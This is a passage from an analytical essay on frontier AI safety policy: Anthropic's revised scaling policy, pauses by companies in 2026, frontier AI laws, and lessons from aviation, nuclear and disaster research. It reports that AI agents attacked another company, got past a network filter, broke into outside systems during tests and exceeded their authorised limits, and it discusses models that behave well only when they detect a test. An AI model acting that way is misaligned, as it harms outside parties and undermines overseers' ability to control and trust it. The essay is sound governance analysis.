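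If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would have forced it to stop or slow down. Karnofsky said he therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Boeing's employees had a comparable motive to play down MCAS, because a finding that pilots needed simulator training would have cost the company money.

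A company can relieve such pressure by removing the consequence of an unwelcome finding or by letting somebody else make the finding. Anthropic mainly removed the consequence. It must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

Anthropic has invited reviews anyway. Its first Risk Report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR examined that part of the report, with access to some confidential material, and said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but an outside reader found a serious weakness in the company's reasoning and could say so publicly, which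 the old policy did not guarantee.

### The critics

Transformer argued that "will not" would be more accurate than "cannot", because Anthropic could refuse to build a model that it couldn't make safe. It concluded that voluntary commitments don't work if even the company supposedly most committed to safety withdraws them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. It wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, but considered it a mistake to stop because of the old policy, because outsiders would think that the company had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold back everyone else.

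Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had faith in the policy, so he did not feel betrayed. A reader asked where he had called it empty before the change, so that people could check his foresight.

Other critics say Anthropic misled people about how binding the pledge was. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one commenter complained that the text had never included the condition that really mattered, which was that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. A defender of the change replied that such policies had always depended on becoming regulation, which now seemed very unlikely.

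Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version but later accepted most of it. They never expected Anthropic to pause, and think it is better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. Their main worry is that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. They also argue that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for a collective solution. Anthropic has at least funded some of that push by donating to the campaign group Public First Action.

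Karnofsky concedes the critics' main point about voluntary promises, as he does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down much because of a policy like this. If he is right, the pledge gave no real protection after 2023, though employees, officials and donors may have relied on it.

The old policy worked where its demands were achievable. It led Anthropic to build hard-to-trick filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This meant changing production systems, persuading busy people in many departments and accepting complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same standard without a public goal. He is less sure that meeting it was the best use of so much effort, and suspects that the focus on protecting model weights took effort away from more ordinary security.

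Anthropic released the new policy in the same week as its public dispute with the Pentagon. A source told reporters that the timing was a coincidence, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal endangered a $200 million contract, so Anthropic was willing to lose money for some principles. But it could still compete without that contract, whereas it could not compete if it stopped training frontier models. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect.

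### What companies gave up in 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week halt to some training of its latest models, which it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A second, broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

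Days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

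| What the company gave up | What happened before | Rule | Staff or customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training for two weeks in August, and its largest run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | No legal order known; its own framework probably contributed | Staff had signed an open letter in July; no known pressure from customers |
| OpenAI: most work with tools on its best models, from September | An agent evaded a network filter | No legal order known | No direct pressure known |
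| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal tests | No legal order known | Customers would have had reason to distrust the model |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests, and some training for several weeks | Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests | No legal order known | No direct pressure known |

Incidents prompted most of these decisions. OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development for models at the critical level, may also have contributed to its pause in August. On 7 August, Reuters reported, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level in hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. But by then its agents had attacked another company.

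The decision on GPT-6.1 comes closest to what the frameworks promised, because OpenAI held the model back from public release after a test found a problem. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since businesses will not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The employees' letter may have made a pause easier to justify to colleagues, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision.

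Both companies acted without waiting for their competitors, contrary to what the payoff table suggests. An incident changes the scores in the table because continuing after one may bring investigations, lawsuits and further break-ins, so a short pause can be in the company's own interest. The August pause also caused fairly little delay. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it classed the model as critical for hacking, and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The September pause could have caused a much longer delay, since OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

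### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

The essay is consistent with version 3.0. Amodei was asking for a way to reach the joint pause in the payoff table, not offering to pause alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need to slow down together, though ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

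Outside evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier, because companies need to know whether their competitors are keeping to it. But the slowdown would also need a way to deal with companies that refuse to join, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to.

### What became law

Anthropic (2026) counts legislation among its policy's successes because several governments now require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks. These laws differ most in what an authority can do if a company writes a poor framework or ignores the one it published.

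| Law | In force | Can an authority stop a model under it? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, on the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

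California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them, but each promise is binding while it remains in the framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. Anthropic describes how it complies with such laws in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep its more ambitious goals out of the legally binding document.

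An early dispute shows how much compliance can depend on the wording of a company's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to stop the model from acting against its users. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said the wording had been unclear but that it was confident it had complied.

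New York came closer to turning the pledge to pause into a legal duty. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

A fine of $1 million would hardly change the incentives of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but the European penalties might. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, fine their developers and, in serious cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

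The EU's code of practice also preserves a version of the promise that Anthropic dropped. Companies that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so how much the code constrains them depends largely on whether the AI Office is willing to reject those criteria. So far, neither the AI Office nor California's attorney general appears to have fined a frontier company or ordered a model off the market.

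## Which lessons carry over to AI

The methods that made flying, nuclear power and medicines safer work only under certain conditions. For example, investigators can study an accident only if someone has noticed it, and a drug regulator needs the power to refuse approval. The table shows how far AI met these conditions in December 2026.

| Device | What it depends on | Whether AI meets the condition |
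|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation and confidential reporting | People notice and count accidents, and investigators can find the causes | In part. Break-ins come to light, but other failures may not, and nobody can fully explain why a model acted as it did |
| Trust based on a long safety record | The product changes slowly | No. Companies replace models within months |
| Inspection by peers | There are few operators, they share losses, and a strict regulator backs the inspectors | In part. There are few frontier companies, but they share losses only partly and no American agency can shut one down |
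| Proof before sale | A regulator can refuse, and tests predict behaviour in use | Mostly no. The EU can withdraw a model but does not approve it first, and models may behave differently in tests |
| Independent professional judgement | Engineers can contradict an employer and still have a career | In part. Some outside posts exist, but most of the expertise is inside the companies |

### Counting accidents and explaining them

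Airlines can't hide a crash, and regulators know how many flights took off, so they can calculate an accident rate. For AI, the number of accidents and the amount of use are both unknown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, monitor and report incidents inconsistently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), there is also no agreed way to compare incident data over time. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 336 public reports of failures by AI agents but warns against treating them as a measure of accident rates, because the reports cover only what somebody chose to disclose. The people who compiled the registry work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

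Even a company's own records may not be enough to estimate how often incidents happen. Anthropic's first review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500, but it missed a fourth incident. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that the public record doesn't support any estimate of frequency.

Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over crash investigators because they can run an exact copy of the model thousands of times. But they need the company's permission, and METR and Redwood could not run the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Reproducing a behaviour also doesn't explain it. Engineers understand metal fatigue well enough to identify other aircraft at risk, but nobody can yet examine a model's parameters and tell which other models would have done the same.

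Of these conditions, field-building can most directly change the supply of independent experts. The FAA licenses pilots and mechanics, so they keep their qualifications when they leave an airline. AI researchers have no equivalent license. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so expertise accumulates inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind each year. Grants and public money can pay for posts outside the companies, as they did for drug-trial statisticians, but those researchers will also need access to the models.

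### Why a clean record proves little

An AI company could point out that people have used its model millions of times without a disaster. We can calculate how strong this evidence is. If each use independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

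| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

The first three rows come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. A single failure would raise the last figure to about 47 million.

Testing is practical when the target is modest. British assessors wanted the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear plant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Aircraft software has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time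 Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. For one experimental program, they estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

They noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. AI companies can similarly test a model on 30 million short questions quite quickly, though a person or a program has to judge every answer. Long tasks are harder to test in such numbers. If each task takes an agent an hour, 10,000 agents would need about four months to complete 30 million.

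By then the company may have replaced the model. OpenAI, for example, planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a new version within two months. Some of the evidence about an old model will apply to a similar new one, but the new model's extra abilities could make new kinds of failure possible. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce fresh evidence for each generation.

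The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some faults may appear only after release. A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, a million tests mostly repeat one result, and testers can't use the rule of three to predict what the model will do elsewhere. Better statistics can't fix this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop looking for new kinds of failure, but its simplest version still assumes that testers draw inputs independently from one unchanging distribution.

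Ordinary safety tests remain useful for common harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to test for a harm that occurs once in 100 attempts. It is far too small for rare harms. Suppose you think it equally likely that a model does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. A clean result on all 520 requests lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

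Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, also shows that improving tests can achieve more than adding tests. For example, an expert attack might make a dangerous model fail nine times in ten and a safe model only once in ten. If a model withstood one such attack, the result would give testers as much information as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark for the same rare harm. The numbers are invented, but the argument supports training skilled testers rather than just buying more computing time.

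### What researchers take from nuclear history and disasters

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early development of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international agreements and domestic safety rules, so much of this literature is about bombs and treaties rather than power stations. The works on domestic safety are fairly recent and tend to be optimistic. Some recommend "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that its risks are below a preset threshold. Developers could not show this for very rare harms by testing alone, because of the rule of three.

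Many of the works also describe differences that make copying difficult. Inspectors can detect uranium more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. AI also changes faster than international bodies can respond, and there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the agreement about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry, lets them learn from failed policies and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failed policy was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason. Hatz's defence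 of the analogy is sensible, but Hatz searched for works that already used it, so the review can't show whether nuclear history is a better guide than aviation or medicine.

Kroll and colleagues study a wider range of disasters and find that organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong behaviour, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and blame operators for design failures. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to recognise the victim. An AI company that relies on a "human in the loop" may similarly leave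 the blame with an employee who had too little control to prevent the harm.

These lessons carry over more easily than most of the devices in the first table, because they concern how people in organisations behave and don't require a stable product or a known accident rate. But studies of disasters can't show how often the same faults lead to one, because they leave out the many companies that rush and suppress bad news without killing anybody. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX.

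Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of existential risk from future AI, which they think distracts from the harm existing systems cause. Their lessons don't depend on that view, because managers who punish bad news will be as slow to hear about a model that deceives its testers as about a biased hiring tool.

The researcher David Manheim argues that other safety measures depend on a company's safety culture, because companies that don't care about safety treat audits as box-ticking or cheat, as carmakers did in emissions tests. He doubts that such a culture will develop by itself in AI. Staff in older industries mostly agree on what the dangers are, and many of them would be hurt in an accident. They also practise safety daily through checklists and drills. AI researchers disagree about the dangers. The worst ones would mostly affect other people, and they are rare or in the future, so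 there is less to practise. Many of these researchers also come from universities, where few people consider the risks of their own work, or from start-ups that value speed. Manheim suggests making the search for future risks routine, for example by regularly trying to make systems fail.

Managers can't simply install a culture, as Kroll and colleagues also warn. Appointing an official critic, for instance, achieves little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality or the critic can't influence decisions. Hospitals are a discouraging precedent. Their staff have professional licences and can see patients being harmed, yet *Safety III*, a paper from MIT, reports that progress in reducing preventable harm has been fairly limited since a famous 1999 American report on medical errors.

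### Whether complex systems must fail

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have disasters no matter how carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Backup devices may not help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly fit this description, since they were exchanging messages again a day after OpenAI approved restarting its tests.

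Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that had avoided disaster for years, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* recalls that scholars generally assumed organisations learned by trial and error, so part of the interest lay in groups whose first error could be their last. In these "high-reliability organisations", people looked constantly for small problems and let whoever knew most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, concluded that an AI system used for dangerous work and the people who run it must together function as an organisation of this kind.

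AI companies could adopt most of these habits, but the researchers also listed stable technical processes as a common feature. A carrier's crew practises with aircraft that change little from year to year, while staff at a frontier AI company may be supervising a model less than three months old.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both schools misunderstood the systems they discussed. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners seldom crash and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon by accident. The high-reliability researchers had mostly studied loosely coupled systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and the aircraft carriers could delay or divert planes when the researchers observed them in peacetime. Leveson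 and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on choices engineers make, often between safety and efficiency.

The example of nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because there were many near misses and, by the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation show only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 20 a year. But the argument about design is persuasive, and AI companies can act on it without a long record. Dobbe applies to AI Leveson's principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A model that always follows instructions is reliable, but dangerous if someone asks it for a weapon. A model that often makes mistakes may be safe if it can't affect anything outside an isolated computer.

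In Leveson's method, system safety, engineers first list the states a system must never enter, then design the equipment, working rules and supervision to prevent them. An AI company could decide that an agent under test must never reach the open internet, and then remove the connection instead of relying on the agent not to use it. It could also require human approval before agents gain administrator access. Such measures slow the work, so they face the same commercial pressure as other safeguards. They are easier to enforce inside the company than after customers have connected the model to their own systems.

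Safeguards can fail together. If one fails 1 time in 10 and another 1 time in 5, both fail 1 time in 50 if the failures are independent. *R-BED* recommends assuming that both could fail as often as 1 time in 10 unless there is evidence of independence. In Challenger's booster, the failure of the first rubber ring led to the failure of its backup. Similarly, an AI agent clever enough to defeat one safeguard may well have learned how to defeat the next.

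### Reform after disasters

Most of the older industries' safety institutions followed disasters, sometimes quickly. The FAA opened its reporting programme five months after the 1974 crash near Dulles, and nuclear companies founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. Congress could respond to the sulfanilamide deaths within a year partly because a drug bill was already pending.

Near misses have been much less effective at creating institutions. The narrow escapes that preceded the Dulles crash and Three Mile Island produced no new system for warning others. Existing institutions sometimes respond well to near misses, as INPO did after Davis-Besse in 2002, but the FAA did not act on the near misses that preceded the Reagan airport collision.

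The AI incidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work and prompted bills to create investigation boards, but Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Nobody died in the incidents, and the best-known victim was another technology company, so most voters had little reason to demand a law. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths either, but it put every nuclear company's operating licence at risk, whereas American AI companies have no such licence.

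Lawmakers can pass AI laws without a disaster, as the EU and California did, and a disaster doesn't guarantee reform. According to Hatz's review, powerful governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the atomic bomb for a brief period after 1945, until mistrust ended the discussion. Field-builders can't choose when such an opportunity comes, but they can have draft laws and trained investigators ready. Otherwise lawmakers may deal only with the latest accident, as they did in 1938, when they required evidence that drugs were safe but not that the drugs worked.

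Waiting to learn from a disaster also works only if people survive it and can still act on the lessons. Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious but recoverable AI disaster and a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible one. The irreversible disaster would come first about 5 per cent of the time. If reforms took effect five years after the first recoverable disaster, the total chance of an irreversible one before then would be about 9 per cent. If the irreversible risk were 1 in 10,000 a year instead, the total would be about 0.1 per cent.

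These rates are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from any safety record. The calculation also assumes that people would learn from the smaller disaster how to prevent the larger one. They might not if the larger disaster came from a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

People who think the irreversible risk is tiny can reasonably object to expensive restrictions, just as critics of the FDA object to delays that lead to deaths. *R-BED* takes the stricter view that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Applied literally, that view would rule out almost any powerful technology, since nobody can reduce the risk of irreversible harm to zero. But some preparations cost so little that even a small risk justifies them. A company can preserve its logs after an incident, and a government can give investigators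 the power to demand them, without delaying any model release.
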